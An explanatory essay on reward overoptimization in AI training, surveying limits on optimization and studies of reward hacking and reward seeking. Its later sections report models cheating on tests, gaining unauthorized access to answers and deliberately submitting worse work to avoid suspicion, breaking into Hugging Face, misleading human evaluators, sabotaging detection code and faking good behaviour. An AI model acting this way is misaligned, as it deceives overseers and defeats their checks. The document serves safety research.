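If developers can find the point where quality peaks and keep a model there, overoptimization is an engineering problem, and how far quality would eventually fall matters less. Otherwise, a limit on optimization is another patch of the kind Yudkowsky expected to work on weak systems and fail later.

Researchers have tested several such limits since 2022, and most help. But the researchers usually relied on a gold reward or known correct answers to find the peak or choose the best setting. A developer training a real model has neither for most tasks.

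### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to end training early. A KL penalty had much the same effect in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where penalized runs had no better gold scores at a given KL distance than unpenalized runs stopped there. Developers still have to choose the stopping point or the strength of the penalty. Under Goldilocks' Law, some level of optimization pressure helps, but the law doesn't identify that level, and the data law is more useful for adjusting a KL budget than for setting one. If the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, a KL penalty may offer almost no protection.

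Too strong a penalty also lowers the gold score. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter language model against a reward model that had learned from comparisons with 25% of the labels flipped, to imitate disagreement among human judges. They needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to prevent the decline, but that weight significantly lowered the final gold score.

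For best-of-n, the developer has to choose n. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derived a limit on how far best-of-n falls short of a better policy. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, it is:

shortfall ≤ C/n + ε√n

Here C measures how rare good answers are under the starting model, and ε is the reward model's typical error on that model's answers. As the number of draws increases, the first term shrinks because the draws are more likely to include a good answer, and the second grows because they are also more likely to include one that the reward model badly overrates. The researchers constructed cases in which the loss does grow this way.

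The n that minimizes this limit is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3). If the reward model's error, ε, is ten times as large on one prompt as on another, and C is the same, the best n is about 4.6 times smaller. Developers don't know C or ε for each prompt, so Huang and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to know where the decline begins.

### Capping how much likelier an answer can become

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, made the classic proposal for limited optimization, the quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction q of a range of ordinary actions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) contrasts it with an agent that tries to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

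If q is 1%, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was. So if one ordinary action in a million causes a disaster, the quantilizer causes a disaster at most once in 10,000 choices, however wrong the score is. A maximizer has no such limit, since it would choose a disastrous action every time if that action had the highest score.

This protection weakens when an agent makes many decisions. If each of ten actions in a row can become twice as likely, the whole sequence can become 1,024 times as likely. A commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, also says that how to train a quantilizer in practice is an open problem.

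Best-of-n has a similar cap, because no answer can become more than n times as likely. But the cap rises with every extra draw. Huang and colleagues designed a method, InferenceTimePessimism, whose cap stays fixed. It draws a batch of answers and uses their scores to set a threshold λ. It then goes through the answers one at a time and accepts each with probability

(score − λ) / (highest possible score − λ)

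or with probability zero if the score is below λ. The first accepted answer is the output. An answer halfway between the threshold and the highest possible score has a 50% chance of acceptance. Drawing more answers doesn't make the method any more selective, because it stops at the first acceptance.

A setting called β determines the threshold, and a larger β makes the method more cautious. In the earlier example, a trick scores one point more than an honest answer and starts with a one-in-a-million probability. With β = 0.05, the trick makes up more than 99% of answers after full optimization under a KL penalty, but only 21 in a million under the pessimistic method at the same value. The drawback is that a rare, brilliant answer can't become more than 21 times as likely either.

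Huang and colleagues tested the method on questions with known answers, using up to 8,192 draws for each. The table gives the change in accuracy on grade-school math problems relative to the starting model, Phi-3-Mini.

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
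| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Pessimistic selection helped most with the worst reward model and did not help with the best one. It was ahead in 8 of 12 comparisons across three sets of questions and four reward models, though many of the differences were not statistically significant.

These figures use the best β for each case, which the researchers could identify only because they knew the correct answers. The ideal β depends on the same unknown quantities as the ideal n. Still, a fixed β guarantees a minimum quality regardless of extra computing, and accuracy stayed nearly flat or rose as the researchers drew more answers. A developer who chooses β badly loses some quality, but drawing more answers doesn't increase the loss.

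### Several reward models instead of one

Developers can also try to detect unreliable scores by training several reward models, called an ensemble, and treating disagreement among them as a warning. For example, one of five reward models might badly overrate a poor answer. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compares three ways to combine the scores, which are to use the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

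| | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.4, 1.4, 1.4, 1.4, 1.4 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Overrated answer | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 4.0 | 1.60 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

Averaging still picks the overrated answer, while the two cautious rules reject it.

The researchers repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models. Their main ensemble had five proxies of 44 million parameters each, trained on the same data with different random seeds, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model provided the gold reward. They ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500. Compared with single reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when a quarter of them were wrong. The gold score did not decline in this range under the two cautious rules, but it did decline under averaging when the labels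 were noisy.

Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented the decline in these runs, with no notable loss of performance. Preventing it with a single reward model required a weight 20 times as large.

Disagreement among the proxies is useful because developers can measure it without a gold reward. When the researchers trained a model on the average score of five proxies, the variance among their scores grew by a factor of 2.5 to 3, so training was moving toward answers on which the proxies disagreed. With noisy labels and a variance penalty, the variance grew by only about 20%.

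In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion using preferences from real people. They pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary answers. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time.

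Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members were pretrained separately. On Reddit summaries, a larger reward model scored the best-of-n output higher than the starting model's output 85.3% of the time when a single reward model selected it. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining.

Reinforcement learning then exposed errors that every member shared. When the researchers trained a chatbot to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about half, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. On another summarization task, training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

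Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that disagreement within an ensemble of reward models is a good warning sign in borderline cases. Far from their training data, however, the models can all make the same mistake, so disagreement stays low while quality falls. The study also found that a language model judge that hadn't seen the preference data detected more reward hacking than a judge trained on it, so a judge with the same training as the proxies can miss part of the decline.

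Combining models from different developers doesn't necessarily solve this. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment that averaged the judgments of four language models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but the trained model still found strategies that worked across evaluators. The more cautious ways of combining scores might have done better, though not against a trick that fools every evaluator.

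*UMM-RM* (2025) reviews versions of ensembles that need less computing, such as several scoring heads on one shared network, or a single reward model made by averaging the weights of several. However, sharing more of the network may reduce the diversity that helped in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

### Limiting which situations an agent reaches

A penalty on individual actions can stay small while their results gradually change. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated insulin controller whose proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The trained controller gives slightly less insulin than usual at each step, which adds little to a KL penalty on its actions. Over time, the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

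They therefore penalize changes in how often the agent reaches each situation and acts in a given way there. To estimate the change, they train a second network to tell the new agent's behavior from the starting agent's. They also replace KL divergence with chi-squared divergence (χ²), which rises much faster when something rare becomes common. They proved that:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²) )

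Both gains are in standard deviations of the reward under the starting policy, and r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward on that policy's behavior. The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and an unrelated remainder. The remainder can shift by at most √χ² standard deviations.

Suppose r = 0.8 and the proxy has gained one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward has gained at least half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4, the lower limit on its gain is −0.25 standard deviations, so the true reward may have fallen.

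This result could help developers decide when to stop because it requires knowing the true reward only for ordinary behavior, which people can usually judge. A developer could estimate r before training and stop while the guaranteed gain is still positive. But the guarantee ends early. For best-of-n, χ² is n²/(2n − 1) − 1. If the proxy scores follow a bell curve, best-of-16 has a guaranteed gain only when r is above about 0.76, and best-of-1,000 only when it is above about 0.99. Quality may keep rising long after the guarantee ends, so the formula identifies a safe place to stop but doesn't locate the peak.

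Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five settings. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better), with the traffic and insulin rewards in thousands.

| Setting | Starting policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
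| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes in a simple grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Without a penalty, every agent ended below its starting level, some far below it. In traffic control, where the proxy was average speed, self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps to keep highway traffic moving freely. With the new penalty, agents achieved most of the possible gain with insulin but little of it in the pandemic simulation. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, penalizing situations is the same as penalizing actions, so the new penalty's small advantage there comes from χ² alone.

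Each figure uses the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. The theory does suggest a strength based on r and the spread of the proxy scores. The new penalty also worked over a wider range of strengths than the usual one. The chatbot has no entry in the last column because the researchers found that a model could also exploit the gold reward with enough optimization.

### Fresh comparisons during training

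Developers can also move the peak by collecting new comparisons during training and retraining the reward model. In Gao and colleagues' formula for repeated rounds, splitting a run into k rounds adds this amount to the gold score:

b × d × log k

For k = 4, log k is about 1.39, so the addition is 1.39 × b × d. With the earlier invented values a = 1 and b = 0.5, a single round peaks at d = 2.7 with a gold score of 1.36. Four rounds covering the same distance would reach 3.24. At d = 7.4, where a single round has lost all its gain, four rounds would have a gold score of 5.1.

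These figures depend on the formula's untested assumptions that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances of the rounds sum to the total. Gao and colleagues also expect the formula to fail when rounds are too short. In the example with a total distance of 2.7, each round covers less than half a nat. That is near the starting point, where they already know their curve has the wrong shape.

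Relabeling also doesn't reduce regressional loss, because picking the outputs that a new reward model scores highest still selects for noise. Wang and colleagues argue that over repeated rounds, models and evaluators adapt to each other and often end up with the same blind spots. If so, b wouldn't stay constant.

But relabeling also lets people see the new answers and notice when they get worse, a benefit the formula leaves out. A standard error of one percentage point requires about 2,500 comparisons, so checking ten stages of a training run would take about 25,000. A large developer could afford this and would find the peak if people could reliably recognize better answers.

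### When people don't notice the errors

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on tasks with known correct answers. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. They trained it separately against two reward models, one built from judgments of such arguments and a more general one built from users' votes comparing chatbots on the site Chatbot Arena.

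In the other task, a different 7-billion-parameter model wrote programs and was rewarded when they passed the two simplest tests for each problem. The researchers chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. The reward agreed with human judges almost as well as they agreed with one another.

The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers and ten students to judge the programs. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, earned more for correct judgments, and didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

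| | Questions, specialized reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong judgments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Approval of incorrect outputs | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | +18.3 points |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. A developer who used approval as the gold reward would have seen steady improvement and kept training. With the specialized reward, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

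The question-answering model had learned to defend wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the evaluators' tests without being fully correct. The researchers also tried a probe, a small classifier that checks a model's internal activity for signs of a behavior. The same method had almost perfectly detected a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here it did no better than chance.

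In Wen and colleagues' study, the models were small, the time limits were strict, and correctness stayed level instead of falling. The researchers could detect the problem because people without time limits had established the right answers and written much more thorough tests. A developer can do the same for a sample of outputs, but it costs more. This doesn't work on tasks where even careful experts can't tell which answer is right.

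### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a widely used product, and then withdrew the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. If so, the flattery came from a change in the mix of rewards, and a stopping point that was safe for the old mix might not have been safe for the new one.

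The tests before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences and how they used it. OpenAI had trained the model partly on the same kind of rating, so a good result was weak evidence that the answers were better.

Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but the expert testers weren't specifically checking for it, and some were more concerned about a change in tone. OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' vague unease alone was enough reason to hold back the update. It chose to trust the users in the trial instead and released the update.

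Two days after completing the release, OpenAI knew that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, then restored the old version. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, so the decline was easy to detect once the model was in wide use. OpenAI could reverse the update, but not the effect of any bad advice that people had already followed.

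OpenAI responded by adding tests for flattery to its release process, which address a failure it had already seen. It also committed to blocking future releases over concerns about a model's behavior, even when the measured results look good. This commitment is more useful against failures nobody has thought to test for, as long as testers can sense that something is wrong.

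## What more capable models do with an imperfect reward

The classical theory predicts mild failures in weak systems, so mild failures in small models aren't evidence against it. More capable models are a better test. If overoptimization is a manageable engineering problem, failures should stay gradual as models improve. If the classical theory is right, a more capable model should sooner or later find a solution that weaker ones couldn't reach, and true quality should drop sharply. The view that the worry is now about training depends instead on whether a trained model has only picked up habits that scored well or has come to pursue the score itself.

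### Two sizes of language model

Gao and colleagues found that a larger language model began to exploit a reward model at about the same point as a smaller one. They optimized models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy, and the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The gap between the proxy score and the gold score, which measures how much of the apparent gain is false, was also nearly the same. A 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results. The larger model gained less from optimization, but it started with better answers.

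Their tentative explanation is that a larger model is only better at imitating the human-written answers it was first trained on, while the reward's influence stays the same.

This result gives the calmer view a little support. The larger model was only five times the size of the smaller one, and both could only write answers. If exploitation jumps at some higher level of ability, the experiment would have missed it. Gao and colleagues raised this possibility, suggesting that deliberate manipulation of the proxy might come with abrupt "phase changes".

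### Sudden drops in simulated traffic

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated environments and trained agents of many sizes on each reward. The largest agents had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. True reward fell as agents got larger in five of the nine cases, and in four of those five it fell suddenly.

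| Environment | Flaw in the reward | True reward as agents grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No fall |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Counts average speed instead of commuting time | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Sudden fall |
| Epidemic policy | Gives health too little weight | No fall |
| Epidemic policy | Ignores political cost | Sudden fall |
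| *Riverraid* (a video game) | Gives smooth flying too little weight | No fall |
| *Riverraid* | Penalizes shooting | No fall |
| Insulin | Counts health risk but ignores the cost of treatment | Fall without a jump |

The clearest case is a self-driving car that has to merge onto a busy highway. Small agents merged and slowed the other cars slightly. Above a certain size, agents stopped the car on the ramp and left it there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that merging slows all 20 cars to 15 meters per second. If one car stays parked while the other 19 drive at 20, the average speed is 19, so the proxy reward, average speed, improves even though the parked car's passengers never reach their destination. This is edge instantiation on a small scale, because the reward left out waiting time on the ramp and that variable went to its limit. Laidlaw and colleagues later saw the same behavior in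 their traffic experiments.

The other cases are less clear-cut. In the epidemic simulation, larger agents imposed restrictions before infections were visible, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. True reward fell only because it also counted the political damage from restricting people who can't yet see a reason for it. In the insulin simulation, larger agents prevented more emergencies but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so roughly 4,200 extra units cancel the saving from one avoided visit, though some patients would gladly pay that much to avoid an emergency.

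In *Riverraid*, a penalty for shooting did no harm, because larger agents flew better, survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints. A few agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting anything. With the other *Riverraid* reward, larger size did no harm, but with longer training true reward rose at first and then fell, much like the curves for language models.

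Two further findings suggest that a sudden drop in the true reward would be hard to anticipate. In most cases the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, even in the agents that exploited the proxy, so checking that correlation would have been falsely reassuring. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Given an acceptable agent and a problematic one, one detector correctly identified the problematic one 89% of the time on a traffic bottleneck but only 45% of the time in the epidemic simulation, slightly worse than chance.

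Supporters of the classical argument can cite these results as the best early evidence that capability matters. But the agents were tiny, and in the merging task the trusted agent's network had a single hidden layer of four units. The threshold there separates a network that can barely drive from one that drives well enough to find the exploit, so we can't infer from it where a language model's thresholds might lie. The researchers also wrote the flaws by hand, and four of the nine did no harm at any model size they tried.

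The difference from Gao and colleagues' result probably comes from what the models could do. The language models started with human writing habits and produced one answer at a time. The traffic agents started with no habits and acted over hundreds of steps, so greater skill gave them new options. Like the language models, today's AI agents start from human text, but like the traffic agents, they act over many steps.

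### Gradual training and sudden habits

A behavior can also seem to appear suddenly during training even when the process behind it is gradual. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the model's developers tried to predict, before reinforcement learning began, which behaviors reinforcement learning would make common. Knowing a behavior's starting rate helped, but the rate could change dramatically during training. They got better predictions by also using the behavior's advantage, meaning how much more reward it earned than the alternatives. They took the idea from population genetics, where the spread of a gene depends on how common it is and how much it helps.

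As a made-up example, suppose a model cheats in one answer in 10,000 when training starts, and the cheat's advantage multiplies its odds by ten every 100 steps.

| Training step | Share of answers that cheat |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 200 | 1% |
| 300 | 9% |
| 400 | 50% |
| 500 | 91% |

The odds of cheating grow at the same rate throughout, but a developer who read 50 answers at each stage would probably find no cheating at step 200 and about 25 cases at step 400.

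The developers used the same approach to predict how much each part of the reward would rise. After they fitted a single constant on one run, the predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. This supports the calmer view, because a change that looks abrupt can still be predictable. But the method doesn't help with the agents that parked the car, because it starts from a measured rate, which is zero for a trick the model can't yet carry out.

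### How often recent models cheat on tests

Recent models write and run software, often on tasks that automatic tests grade, so researchers can count how often the models cheat. In June 2025, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks, but in under 1% of its attempts at a broader set of software tasks. One difference was that o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks.

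Newer models still exploit imperfect rewards, sometimes in ways that no summarizer from 2020 could have. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites METR's evaluation of the later GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had run in its standard agent setup. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. The paper also cites a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos, in which the model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

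Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) write in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that hacks have become more varied and sophisticated as models have improved, and that some have caused real incidents. METR concluded in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

These reports support the classical prediction that more capable systems find worse solutions to the same kind of flawed goal, but they can't be combined into a curve of hacking rate against capability. The rate for o3 differs more than thirtyfold between two sets of tasks, so a comparison between models means little unless the tasks, instructions and monitoring are the same. Also, a skipped test and a break-in each count as one hack in these rates, while the classical theory is mostly about severity.

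A falling rate would also be hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues point out that when developers penalize the hacks a monitor catches, training can reinforce the hacks the monitor misses. A monitor that is useful early in training may therefore detect very little later. The calmer view needs evidence that cheating has become rarer by a measure that was not used in training.

### Hacking a reward and seeking it

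High rates of cheating don't show that a model is reward seeking, meaning that it reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on it. Reward hacking can occur without reward seeking, and vice versa. Alex Meinke of Apollo Research, a co-author of the work by Højmark and colleagues, complained in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) that people keep confusing the two.

His example of hacking without seeking is a well-known game-playing agent that steered a boat in circles to collect points. The agent exploited its reward without having any concept of reward. His example of seeking without hacking is a hypothetical model that could hard-code the answers to some unit tests, but reasons that a grader would probably catch it and does the work properly. The model behaves as the developers wanted, but would behave differently if it thought nobody was checking.

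The boat fits Turner's claim that reward usually shapes a model without becoming its goal. The careful coder is much more like the child in Turner and Baker's parable who studies how his mother judges plans. Nobody can tell that coder from an honest one by watching it work, because the two would act differently only if the grader rewarded something else.

### Testing whose preferences a model follows

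Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI built their experiment around that difference. They changed what a model believed about its grader and measured how its behavior changed. To change the belief, they trained each model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that treated the grader's preference as an established fact. Stating the preference in the prompt would not have worked, because capable models often take such a statement as a test and do what they think the tester wants.

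A belief about the grader alone would be ambiguous. If a model learns that its grader likes a certain coding style and adopts it, the model may just be assuming that users like it too. So the documents always set the grader against someone else. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers style f and users prefer the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is:

grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite)

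A model that ignores both preferences has a gap of zero, and one that always sides with users has a negative gap.

They applied this to four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint they trained 36 copies, covering three coding style choices (single or double quotation marks, for example) and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's advantage over each of the other three authorities grew from the early checkpoint to the late one. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing documents, those gaps should have grown as well.

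Because quotation marks are harmless, the researchers repeated the experiment with a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| What the documents said | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
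| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Gap | 16 points | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model came under pressure to falsify a regulatory report, gave the same pattern.

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had seen any documents, so telling it that the grader rewards finishing changed little. Telling it that the grader rewards honesty lowered the rate to 9%. This fits a model that already assumed graders want finished tasks. Its honesty therefore depended on what it believed about grading, and a developer who saw only the 9% result would have thought the model fairly honest.

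The method also passed a test on models whose tendencies the researchers knew. Redwood Research had separately trained two models to cheat on tests. With this training, the average grader gap for one coding style rose from 33 points to 86 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. According to the researchers' summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), this matches Redwood's impression that Kimi K2.5 had absorbed the cheating less deeply.

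There are several reasons for caution:

- The o3 checkpoints are intermediate versions without safety training, and people never used them as a product.
- The increase was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. Højmark and colleagues don't know why.
- When they trained a model to please users above all, the method still found it siding slightly with the grader on three of four tests. They blame that particular model, which had started with a bias toward the grader, but the measurement may lean the same way.
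- Documents about two authorities can differ in ways nobody noticed, and that could favor one of them.

The forum post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an outside attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, which did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. This was a course project on one model, and Olmo 3 probably went through much less reinforcement learning than o3, so the two results don't contradict each other. But the Olmo result does count against the idea that any reinforcement learning of this kind produces reward seekers.

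Nothing in these experiments meets Turner's own standard for admitting he was wrong, which requires a model to prefer reward without the task to the task without reward. A model that breaks a promise in order to finish its work is still doing the task. Højmark and colleagues give one example that comes closer. A user asked for a random odd number, a stray block of data indicated that the grader rewarded even ones, and the late checkpoint answered 4. But they picked that transcript for its clarity, and across their tests for reward seeking, two o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of cases.

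Even so, the trend is some evidence against Turner's prediction that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce reward seeking spontaneously. The o3 run was ordinary in the sense that nobody designed it to make the model care about graders, but the model became more sensitive to them anyway. The result fits the view that the worry is what training instills, though it supports the pessimists who hold that view more than it supports Turner.

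### Why varied training may favor reward seeking

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows how training can spread a trait that nobody rewards. It borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is:

change in average trait = covariance(trait, fitness) / average fitness

In the equation, reward takes the place of fitness. Suppose half of a model's answers sound confident, and 60% of the confident answers and 40% of the hesitant ones are correct. The covariance between confidence and reward is 0.05. Dividing it by the average reward of 0.5 gives 0.1, so the share of confident answers rises from 50% to 60%, even though the reward counts only correctness. In experiments with a very simple model, traits that correlated positively with reward spread and traits that correlated negatively declined, as the equation predicts. A trait that no answer displayed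 couldn't spread.

Reward seeking could spread in the same way if models that think about the grader score better. *Physics of RL*, a forum post that works through a toy model, gives a reason to expect this when training is varied. If a model makes 100,000 practice attempts in a single environment, a trick that works only there gets as much practice as the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. If the attempts are spread across 1,000 environments, each local trick gets about 100 attempts, while the general strategy can still benefit from all 100,000. In the toy model, reward seeking can start out very rare and still take over if training is varied enough.

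*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops this into a general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework is meant to replace verbal arguments about what training favors with measurements of the pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers report that it held up in tests across several reinforcement-learning setups. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of compute, favors strategies that work across environments, including reward seeking.

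This makes the critics' reply to Turner more precise by specifying when seeking reward has a large enough advantage over doing the task to matter. But doing what the user asked also works across environments, so a variety of environments favors it too, and reward seeking has an advantage only where the reward is wrong. An account of how traits spread also can't establish how common reward seeking is at the start of training, or how much harm a reward seeker would do.

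### Wider misbehavior learned from cheating

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learns to cheat on coding tests can start misbehaving in ways unrelated to tests. They took a pretrained model, gave it documents that described ways to cheat, and trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training that they knew to be exploitable. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways its training had never rewarded. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with people who had bad intentions, and faked good behavior. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

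Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting removed most of the wider misbehavior, though it kept cheating. Højmark and colleagues note that later work found this remedy can still leave a model with undesirable habits.

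The study is hard to fit into the picture of smooth overoptimization, because the harm spread far beyond the task with the bad reward. It best fits the view that the worry lies in training. The model exploited the same tests whether or not it had permission to cheat, but its dispositions turned out very different in the two cases. So the damage depended on what the model learned about itself from exploiting the tests, and not simply on how high the score was or how hard the model pushed for it.

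The result shows what can happen but not how often, because the researchers supplied the tricks and chose tasks that allowed them. A developer who removes exploitable tasks would give a model fewer chances to learn the lesson, but the cheating rates of recent models suggest that developers haven't removed them all.

### How far a reward seeker would go

If later models do become reward seekers, they would still differ from the maximizer in the classical argument. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* compares schemers, which secretly pursue a long-term goal that requires control of the world's resources, with fitness-seekers, a broad class of systems that pursue whatever training selects for. A model that cares only about the reward for its current action shares no goal with other copies of itself, and many such models would be satisfied with few resources. Redwood therefore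 considers fitness-seekers notably safer than schemers and easier to defend against. It also considers them more likely to arise.

That makes edge instantiation somewhat less worrying, since a passing grade is a much more limited goal than a universe of smiles. But the argument about capped scores applies here too, since tampering with the grader may raise a model's chances of passing. Redwood expects reward seekers to pose some of the same catastrophic risks as schemers, and thinks wildly superhuman ones would pose an enormous risk of escaping human control.

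The effect of further training depends on why the model wants the reward. If it seeks reward now in order to do something else later, more training may only teach it about its graders without changing its aims. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list that Apollo Research circulated to attract other researchers, gives this as the best reason to expect such a model to resist correction. The list suggests that today's models more likely value the reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues' measurements can't distinguish the two kinds of model, because both follow the grader as long as one is present.
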